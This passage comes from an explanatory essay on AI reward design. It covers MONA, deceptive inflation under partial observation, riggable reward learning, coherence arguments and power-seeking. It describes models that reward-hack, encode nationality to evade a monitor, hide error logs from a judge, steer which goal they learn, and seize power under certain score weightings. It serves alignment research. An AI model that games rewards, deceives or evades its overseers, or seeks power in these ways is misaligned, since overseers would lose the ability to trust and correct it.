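where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. They describe Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea, and they cite earlier findings that human feedback often contains foresight and that agents can learn from it myopically.

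MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. An early step sets up the strategy and a later one collects the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward reinforces the early step. Under MONA, the early step needs the overseer's approval regardless of the later reward. She doesn't need to recognise the strategy, as long as the preparation for it looks less useful to her than doing the task as intended.

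Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent's policy is optimal if approval is ideal. They also prove that if the overseer rates actions by how well some expert would do afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

In the corridor, the robot can do much better than the expert. Suppose the judge assumes that after the next move the robot will always flip a coin at M. When the robot is at M and last touched L, she values going right at 3.13 and going left at 2.13. At L, she values stepping to M at 2.37 and staying at 2.13. A robot that always takes the move she values most patrols perfectly, for a return of 4.74 from L, while the coin-flipping expert and any robot that imitated it would get only 2.37. The improvement still depends on both the judge and the robot knowing which end the robot touched last.

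### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

In the first test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was mainly the share of tests it passed. The dataset had 1,149 problems, 500 of them for evaluation, and each method had ten training runs. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to show any improvement.

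With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then simple code that passed them. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

In the second test, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

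Across five runs, the MONA models scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary models scored higher, so the ordinary models must have been using nationality. The monitor failed to detect this, giving average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, an English applicant's summary described the same finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary models' scores fell sharply, while the MONA models' scores hardly changed.

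The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 4 × 4 cells with a hole in one corner and two boxes. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can get both boxes into the hole by first pushing one in front of the camera to block its view.

Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With perfect approval and a horizon of one step, it pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it became more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera required more boxes, but a designer who doesn't know what hacks are possible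 can't rely on this.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the original study's released data for agents that used neural networks:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures do not come from new training runs, so they are not an independent replication of the result. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always hacked. The policy unlearned the hack, which suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

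### Where the approval comes from

The coding experiment's result depends on how the rater scored tests. If the rater had scored them purely on correctness, trivial tests would have earned as much reward as thorough ones, and the model would have had no incentive under MONA to write thorough ones. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, told Filan (2025) in an interview that the rater was instructed to check correctness but implicitly also favoured fuller tests a little. He thinks this is the main reason the MONA model didn't write trivial ones. The team didn't test a rater that looked only at correctness.

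Lindner said this was somewhat intentional, because the rater is meant to simulate a person who can't check everything but finds ten trivial tests odd. Both training methods used the same rater, so its preference alone can't explain the difference between them. But MONA needed a rater that liked honest work slightly better than preparation for a hack.

Approval that depends on results can bring the hacks back. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer approved each summary based on how well a frozen model's decision turned out. The MONA model then learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the frozen model detected. Farquhar and colleagues place ways of producing approval on a scale. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself. At the other end, she watches the whole episode and gives each action credit for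 the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

A more capable judge isn't always safer. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that the overseer of the loan model consults a prediction market. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, without mentioning that the score comes from cheating. Filan concludes that a judge is dangerous when they can foresee that a plan will succeed but can't see what is wrong with its method. Lindner agrees but expects such cases to be uncommon when a person simply thinks a plan through.

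Filan also put one of Ngo's arguments to Lindner, in which an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and the judge rates the first paragraph by imagining the rest. If she imagines a bestseller and misses the propaganda in it, she approves of the first step towards propaganda. Lindner accepted that the best policy under MONA could still be harmful in this way. He replied that training is unlikely to find such a policy, because nothing rewards the agent for moving towards it step by step. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how training usually goes, and Farquhar and colleagues say they can't prove a general guarantee.

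### Costs and limits of MONA

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the coding test, a model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long code. A designer who uses MONA therefore has to choose steps short enough for someone to evaluate, though it is uncertain how short they must be for a very capable agent. Lindner suggests, for example, judging a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day.

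Performance also suffers, because the agent won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled expert observers at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. He says the professionals took the move seriously once they saw it, and that the top players of the time might have rated it highly. He proposes training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it can surpass the amateur.

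In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for systems of that time, because developers could probably still detect and correct hacks. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it. They compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with weak antibiotics.

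All three environments are artificial, and Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but didn't achieve them.

Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

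As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to hack. His agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. The result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe, since longer training could produce a competent, honest agent or bring back the hack.

### Foresight, and what the agent learns

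How much the judge's limited foresight matters depends on the task. The corridor judge only has to remember one fact and look one move ahead, so training on approval doesn't reduce performance. For harder tasks, the argument for approval is that people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. Lindner says this is his experience with research proposals, and he expects that an agent trained on his feedback could become much better at research than he is. He doesn't claim that it would match ordinary reinforcement learning with a perfectly specified reward.

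The other worry is what a trained agent will do once the judge is gone. As with the guards on the ring, we can't tell from perfect patrols whether a robot has learned a rule, such as "go right after L and left after R", or a goal, such as visiting the two ends as often as possible.

If someone locks the door between M and R, a robot that pursues the goal may look for another way through, including ways the judge would never have allowed. MONA doesn't rule this out, because it changes only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model may still pursue hacks that its training did not encourage. A judge who is present at run time can see the locked door and rate the robot's options again, but she then has to watch every patrol.

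## When the judge sees or believes only part of the history

A judge's ratings of a patrol are only as accurate as her record of it. Suppose she watches the ring through a single camera that shows only whether the guard is at A. A guard that walks clockwise from A disappears for three steps and then comes back. So does a guard that steps to B, waits there for two steps and steps back. The recordings are identical, so her ratings cannot favour the patrol. If the designer also subtracts a little reward for each move, to save energy, the guard will hide at B, because hiding takes two moves and a round takes four.

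A second camera solves the problem if it is at B, but not if it is at C. With cameras at A and C, a guard that walks A, B, C, B, A and never visits D looks the same as one that completes the round. With cameras at A and B, a guard that goes from A to B, disappears for two steps and returns to A must have passed through C and D, because no other route fits. The judge therefore needs to see only enough to rule out the other routes.

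### Rewarding what looks good

When the recording leaves gaps, the judge has to guess what happened in them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes this guess in its model of her choices. Her belief about a recording assigns a probability to each trajectory that might have produced it. She values the recording at the expected return under that belief, and her choices between recordings follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these values.

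Standard preference learning assumes that the judge saw everything. If each trajectory always produces the same recording, unlimited comparisons therefore teach it each trajectory's apparent return, which is the value she gives to the recording. An agent trained on this reward does whatever looks best to her.

Suppose the judge values a full round of the ring at 4 points, standing at A for the same four steps at 1, and hiding at B at 0. If she thinks an absent guard is walking round with a probability of 75 per cent, she values a recording with a three-step gap at 3 points, whether the guard patrolled or hid. If she puts the probability at only 10 per cent, she values it at 0.4 points, and a robot trained on her choices will stand in front of the camera for ever.

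Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the reference, and the judge overestimates its return by more on average.
- Overjustification: the policy is truly worse than the reference, and the judge underestimates its return by less on average.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The guard that stands in front of the camera is an example of overjustification. It gives up 3 points of real value, but the judge no longer underestimates it, as she would have underestimated the patrol by 3.6. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire hour-long meeting proving how much he worked last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

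They prove that if naive training produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not among those that look best, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The trained policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so it must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation or both. Higher overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation in a policy that is worse is overjustification.

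The theorem assumes that the judge's belief stays the same whatever policy the agent learns. If she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, she could work out what the robot does off camera, and the apparent and true returns would agree on average. In practice, training keeps changing the policy, so her beliefs about it may be out of date.

### Hiding errors in a log

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a package that needs the drivers), or try to install CUDA with a command that hides any error message. The judge sees only the log.

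The drivers are worth 1 point and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs another r points. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. Let h be the probability that the judge gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r), while a log with an error message is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore looks better than showing them whenever

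h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, hiding a failure increases the expected return unless the judge is more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The table gives expected returns for two cases with r = 1.

| After installing the drivers | 50% chance of success, h = 0.5: true return | Apparent return | 10% chance of success, h = 0.9: true return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
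| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When h = 0.5, the agent learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. When h = 0.9, it should stop, because the installation will probably fail. But stopping looks suspicious, so the agent attempts the installation anyway, in full view, which is overjustification.

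More suspicion fixes the first of these cases, but it does not work in general. In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful installation leaves no message, though the agent can ask for a long log that the judge would rather not read. The best behaviour is to try installing NumPy without the long log, which has a true return of 3 when the chance of success is 50 per cent. No level of trust in silent logs makes this behaviour look best to the judge. If she thinks a silent log has more than a 30 per cent chance of meaning success, the agent does best by not trying to install NumPy and letting her assume that it succeeded. If she thinks the chance is lower, the agent produces the long log.

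### Correcting for the judge's beliefs

A designer who knows what the judge believes can look for a return function that explains her choices given those beliefs. This may not be enough. If a recording from the single camera is worth 3 points to a judge with 75 per cent trust, all the designer learns is that

0.75 × (value of a round) + 0.25 × (value of hiding) = 3

Values of 4 and 0 fit this equation, but so do 0 and 12. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, which consists of all changes to the return function that average to zero under the judge's belief for every recording. They consider only returns that are sums of state rewards, which rules out some of these changes.

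They tested the correction on the two installation examples:

| Example | Naive learning | Learning with the judge's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, h = 0.5 | hides errors | hides errors |
| CUDA, h = 0.9 | tries in full view | stops (correct) |
| NumPy, 90% trust in a silent log | stops | installs quietly (correct) |
| NumPy, 10% trust in a silent log | produces the long log | installs quietly (correct) |

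The correction fails in the top row because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log with or without the hiding command. The judge's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, so a return function that greatly favours the hiding command fits those choices perfectly. The same ambiguity exists in the row below, where Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result to luck.

The NumPy case is unambiguous because returns are sums of state rewards. The designer can work out the value of stopping from other trajectories whose logs are unmistakable, and from that the value of a silent success. This wouldn't be possible if the reward could depend on the whole history, because the value of one trajectory would then give no information about the value of another. History-based goals such as the corridor patrol therefore need more informative recordings or some other restriction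 on the reward.

These experiments are proofs of concept. A program played the judge, and the learner received the judge's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned return. But real judges don't hold a probability for every possible trajectory, and nobody could write all those probabilities down for a complicated environment.

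### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025) propose a more realistic model in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The judge thinks in terms of features of the whole trajectory, such as "the guard completed a round". The return is a weighted sum of these features, as in *CRED*, so it doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for single steps. Her feedback depends on how strongly she believes each feature is present, and her beliefs may be wrong.

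If the designer knows the features and the judge's beliefs about them, the ambiguity disappears whenever every trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of the features the judge believes she sees in the recordings. On the ring, one fully filmed patrol is enough. She rates it at 4, so a round is worth 4, and the equation for the single camera then gives hiding a value of 0.

In another of their examples, a judge rates four blocks of code, one of which contains a security flaw that she misses. The designer cannot learn from her ratings how she values security flaws, and a return function that rewards them fits her feedback. The designer can fix this by adding one block with a flaw that the judge notices. She still misjudges the original flawed block, but this does no harm because the designer knows that she missed its flaw.

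This requirement is hard to meet, since the designer may have missed the flaw too. Lang and Forré relax it by showing that the designer can use a different model of the judge, as long as that model can represent every combination of goals and feedback that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from large AI models, whose internal representations may already contain the judge's concepts, but they haven't tested this.

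### When the learner can't see the state either

So far, only the judge has lacked information, while the system that learns the reward has known where the robot was. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that sees only noisy observations. Two histories can then lead to the same observation, and a reward model without memory has to give both the same reward.

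Their learner instead fits the reward to its belief about the hidden state. It calculates this belief with a model of the environment, which it also has to learn. Errors in the model cause errors in the belief, which cause errors in the reward. More comparisons reduce sampling error but not the error from a wrong model.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the error in the beliefs stays bounded if the influence of past states fades quickly enough. They measure how quickly it fades by a number α, which must be below 1. The expected error is then at most 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error that each step adds, so for α = 0.5 it is at most twice that bound. The condition requires different hidden states to have some chance of leading to the same next state. The corridor violates it if the hidden state includes the last end touched, because that part of the state never changes while the robot waits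 at M. The guarantee is therefore least useful for tasks like patrolling, where a fact from the past still matters. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still work in such cases.

### Limited attention

A judge with a complete recording can still miss what matters in it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives two reasons why judges might split evenly between two clips. The clips may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

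Xing adds two quantities to the model:

log-odds of choosing X over Y = η + β × (difference in value)

The difference in value is the one the judge would find if she considered the clips carefully. β measures how much attention she gives the comparison, and η covers habits such as preferring the clip on the left. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the fitted rewards all shrink or grow together, which does no harm. If β varies, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when most judges choose correctly in every comparison.

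Suppose that, among the corridor clips, X (the patrol) is worth 4 points, Y is worth 2, and the "mostly left" clip is worth 0. The recording of X is dark, so β is 0.1 in any comparison that includes X and 1 in all others.

| Comparison | Difference in value | β | Share choosing the better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 2 | 0.1 | 55% |
| X with "mostly left" | 4 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Y with "mostly left" | 2 | 1 | 88% |

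If each pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the clips by their average share of wins. X, the patrol, wins 57 per cent of its comparisons and Y wins 67 per cent, so the fitted reward ranks Y higher. Giving the reward a memory doesn't prevent this, because the fit already gives each clip its own score.

Collecting more choices won't correct the ranking. Xing proves that values, attention and habits can't be told apart from choices alone. Even a learner that knows β needs a number of choices proportional to 1/β² to tell which of two clips is better, so it needs about a hundred times as many choices if the judge pays a tenth of the attention. A better recording or more time to watch it may help more than a larger panel of judges.

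A designer can at least test for the problem. If one reward explains all the choices, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. Here, going from X to Y to "mostly left" and back to X gives 0.2 + 2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Xing finds loops with sums further from zero than chance would explain in people's votes between language models on the comparison site Chatbot Arena. This fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because voters who want different things can also produce nonzero sums. The test also misses habits that act like a reward, such as a general preference for a familiar format.

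### Peaks and endings

People also sum up what they have noticed in ways a designer might not want. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 22 of 32 people chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

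Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in patients who reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later ratings of the whole procedure depended mostly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it took. This pattern is usually summarized as the peak–end rule, under which people rate an experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end. A 2022 meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues confirmed that the rule predicts overall ratings well, but the plain average of all the moments did about equally well. The two averages are usually correlated, so the rule matters most when an experience has an unusual peak or ending.

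An agent in training can create such cases. Suppose a supervisor's opinion of a guard at each minute is a number from 0 to 10. One guard earns a steady 6 for ten minutes. Another earns 2 for eight minutes and 9 for the last two, averaging 3.4. Under the peak–end rule, the steady guard gets 6 and the other gets 9. A reward model with memory can learn this rule because it only has to store the best moment so far. It would train the robot to idle until just before the recording stops.

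Whether the model should reproduce the rule depends on what the ratings are for. If the designer wants people to remember an experience fondly, as with a film or a holiday, the peak and the end are part of the goal. A patient's memory of a colonoscopy also matters if it affects whether they come back for the next one. But a good ending to a recording of a guard's patrol doesn't make the building safer. In that case the judge's ratings are meant to measure how well the building was guarded, so the designer should correct the bias.

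Some goals do give special weight to extremes or endings. The longest time a post went unwatched may matter more than the average, and a delivery robot has to end up at the right address. A judge's choices alone can't show whether she is biased or right to give weight to the end. The designer can get more evidence by showing her the same patrol cut at different points. If her opinion of the guard changes with the cut, and she says it shouldn't have when she sees both versions, the change is probably due to bias. The designer can also ask her to rate each action given what came before, then combine the ratings by a rule she has approved.

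### Steering the judge

All the errors so far arise from how the judge sees or sums up what the agent did. An agent that learns its goal while it acts may also be able to influence which goal the judge gives it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor only 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal worth more points by asking the mother. A patrol robot could do the same by reporting to the more lenient of two supervisors.

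Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it will learn on average. An agent with such a process may accept a guaranteed loss to get an easier goal. If asking the mother costs 1 point under either goal, the child still asks her and ends up with 9 points instead of 1.

An agent can still have a reason to interfere with an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that swaps the two goals, so that it wants its opponent to win. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press the button, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

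The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which guarantees that it is also unriggable. In an uninfluenceable process, the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. For example, if the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals what they think.

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer fixes a default policy, and the agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy, regardless of what it actually does. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two parents, money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

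| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its true reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking because it treated both goals as equally likely until it heard an answer. It preferred a 50% chance that its goal was the money to a definite instruction to fetch the stethoscope.

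These agents knew how their learning process worked and planned around it, which is a strong assumption. Short-sighted training such as MONA also weakens the incentive to steer the judge.

With uninfluenceable learning, people lose most of their ability to correct the goal as they go. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. For the guard on the ring, this removes one of the main advantages of a human judge, who could otherwise tell it to turn back from a jammed door. If the default policy is to stand at A, a counterfactual robot follows the instructions the judge would have given to a robot that never reached the door.

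## What this implies for specifying an AI system's goals

Suppose the designer of the corridor finds that her robot never goes back to L. At least three different mistakes could have led to this:

- She chose a type of reward that can't express the task. She wrote a Markov reward on positions that favours R slightly, but no other numbers would have made the patrol strictly optimal either.
- A suitable reward exists, but she wrote a different one. She used the two-state reward machine with a sensor for L that also responds at M, so the robot keeps earning points by going back and forth between M and R.
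- She wrote the right reward, but the robot learned something else. During training, a lamp lit up at whichever end the robot had to visit next, and the robot learned to walk towards the light. The lamp at R is now stuck on.

Giving the reward a memory helps only if the designer chose an unsuitable type of reward, and even then it doesn't always help. Recording more of the past doesn't make modal tasks easier, such as always being able to return to the start. Memory doesn't repair a faulty sensor, and a larger machine gives the designer more places to make such a mistake. A judge who sees only part of the patrol can also teach the wrong reward, which may lead to deceptive inflation. Memory doesn't help with the lamp either, because walking towards the light and patrolling earned the same reward throughout training.

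*Reward Function Design* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the last two mistakes. Byrnes uses "outer misalignment" for a reward that encourages behaviour the programmer didn't want, and "inner misalignment" for an agent whose learned motivations differ from its reward. Inner misalignment can arise because an agent that plans ahead usually judges its plans by a learned estimate of their value, and this estimate may be wrong in new situations. The reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which may be too late. His example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though taking it would trigger the brain's reward system. This is good for the person, but a programmer who relied on the reward to predict behaviour would be wrong.

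### A reward for any behaviour whatsoever

A reward that can depend on the whole history can express almost anything. The drawback is that it can make any deterministic policy strictly optimal, however strange. For example, suppose the policy is to patrol the ring for a week and then pace between A and B for ever. If the robot earns 1 whenever it makes the move this policy would choose after the same history, and 0 otherwise, the policy is strictly optimal for the same reason that clockwise rounds of the ring were when every clockwise step earned 1.

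The construction needs a small change if the robot can end the run. Suppose the policy is to switch itself off at once, or to stand still if it fails to do so. Switching off gives a total reward of 1, while refusing gives 0 at first and then 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9, for standing still, so the robot does better by refusing. The designer can prevent this by giving no reward after the first wrong move.

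Every deterministic behaviour therefore maximises some utility over histories. In either of the two toy worlds, a policy for the first ten moves must choose one of three options after each of 29,524 possible histories. Each of the 3²⁹⁵²⁴ resulting policies is optimal for some reward over histories. If all we know about a robot is that it maximises some utility over histories, we can't predict any of its moves.

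A limit on memory makes the claim informative again. If we know that a guard is maximising the return from the four-state machine for visiting A, B, C and D in order, we can predict that it will turn back when a door jams.

### The coherence debate

This matters for AI because, according to one argument, any sufficiently capable agent will look as if it maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves him with the original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another strategy (here, keeping the slice) does strictly better.

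Yudkowsky makes the same point about a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each cost $100,000 and save three lives. The same money could have saved 30 people. Leaving aside options too large for the budget, an administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows must behave as if a life had a consistent price. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But a very capable machine may look coherent to people because they won't be able to spot its mistakes.

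A guard on the ring seems to behave like the pizza customer. It goes from A to B, then to C, to D and back to A, and has less energy than when it started. The trip was a waste if the guard cares only about where it stands, but the guard has done its job if it cares about completing rounds.

Rohin Shah made this objection in general terms in 2018. A robot that twitches on the floor may be maximising a utility function that assigns a value of 1 to exactly those twitches, so coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals in any recognisable way. Even the pizza customer could be coherent because, as Byrnes suggests, he may not care about pizza but enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

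Richard Ngo considered two meanings of "coherent" for behaviour that unfolds over time. If preferences are over states, the pizza customer and the patrolling guard are both incoherent, and so are many people with sensible goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded, since the records could be missing or false. If preferences are over whole trajectories, all these goals are allowed, but then no observed behaviour is incoherent.

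Ngo found that restricting preferences to states doesn't fully solve the problem either. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything, just as a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy on the ring optimal. An agent may also have odd beliefs that make its behaviour reasonable. In the real world, nobody returns to exactly the same state, because they are slightly older and remember the trip. He concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of what an AI system will do, and that no theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than trajectories.

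Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the question is what behaviour is likely, not what is possible. She also argues that coherence applies to an agent's internal preferences as well as its actions. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6, a dollar more than at the start, and still can't attend morning classes. This sequence is ideal under some utility function. But if the program wants the user to have a good membership and also to have money, its preferences conflict, and it or its makers have a reason to change them.

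Grace expects such changes to make an agent less wasteful, and so better at pursuing roughly what it wanted before. A program that values red balls inconsistently will probably settle on a fixed price for them, and is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of purchases. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals.

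Shah is right about what the mathematics implies, and Grace's reply is more useful for forecasting, although it rests on guesses about what goals AI systems will start with. Neither gives any reason to expect a patrol robot to abandon the goal of patrolling. If the robot has a consistent goal of completing rounds, it has no conflict to resolve, so the pressure Grace describes would only make it patrol more efficiently.

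### Whether goals over histories make power less useful

The coherence debate matters mainly because some goals give an agent a reason to gain resources or to prevent people from switching it off. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alex Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and ask when gaining it is useful for most goals.

For example, suppose a robot has to choose between a closet, whose door locks behind the robot, and a lobby that leads to three rooms. It then gives five more commands, each naming one of the rooms. If it chose the lobby, each command moves it from wherever it is to the named room. If it chose the closet, the commands do nothing. Someone sets the robot's goal by giving every possible outcome a random value drawn from the same distribution, and the robot chooses whichever route leads to the outcome with the highest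 value.

| What the goal depends on | Outcomes through the closet | Outcomes through the lobby | Chance that the lobby is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final place | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| The sequence of places | 1 | 243 | 99.6% |
| The sequence of places and commands | 243 | 243 | 50% |

In the top row, swapping the closet's value with that of one of the rooms turns any goal that favours the closet into one that favours the lobby. There are three rooms, so three times as many goals favour the lobby as the closet. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a similar argument to show that if one branch of a map contains a copy of the other, more reward functions have optimal policies that take the larger branch.

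Turner has drawn the same contrast between kinds of utility function. Most goals strongly favour keeping options open if utility depends on what the agent observes over time, but this tendency disappears if utility can also depend on the agent's own actions, including those with no effect. A goal that depends on history can therefore make power more or less useful. The robot's preference for the lobby disappears only when its goal can depend on which commands it gives in a locked closet, which few designers would want.

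Patrolling is a goal about the sequence of places visited. Even with a goal that depends on history, the corridor robot has a reason to prevent someone from switching it off at the start if it can, because it would lose its entire return. An approval-directed agent has less reason to do so, because it considers only how the judge would rate its next action.

Designers don't pick goals at random, so such counts are weak evidence about any particular agent. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers only goals that fit what happened in training. Training doesn't determine the value of states the agent never visited, so the same swapping argument applies to them. If an agent in a new situation can either shut down or end up in one of n other lasting states, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of these goals. With three such states, this is again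 75 per cent. But the proof assumes a drastic change from training, in which none of the new states occurred.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the results of Turner and colleagues depend on symmetries in the environment and assumptions about rewards, and don't establish that deployed systems will inevitably seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but proves that no such notion of power can rank all of an agent's options. In many situations, knowing that power is generally useful doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

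### Wanting people to stay in control

Byrnes hopes to use preferences about the course of events to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. He calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world long after the agent has finished acting. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes an agent with both kinds of preference. It scores each plan on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control, then combines the two scores to choose between plans.

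Whether humans remained in control, like whether an agent patrolled, can't be judged from the final state alone. An agent scored only on whether humans are in control at the end could take power, make its paperclips, and then hand power back. The second score, for human control, must therefore depend on the whole plan.

The plan the agent chooses depends on how it combines the scores. Suppose a cooperative plan scores 0.6 for paperclips and 1 for control, while a plan to seize power scores 1 for paperclips and 0 for control. If both scores count equally, the cooperative plan gets 0.8 overall and seizing power gets 0.5, so the agent cooperates. If paperclips have 80 per cent of the weight, the cooperative plan gets 0.68 and seizing power gets 0.8, so the agent seizes power.

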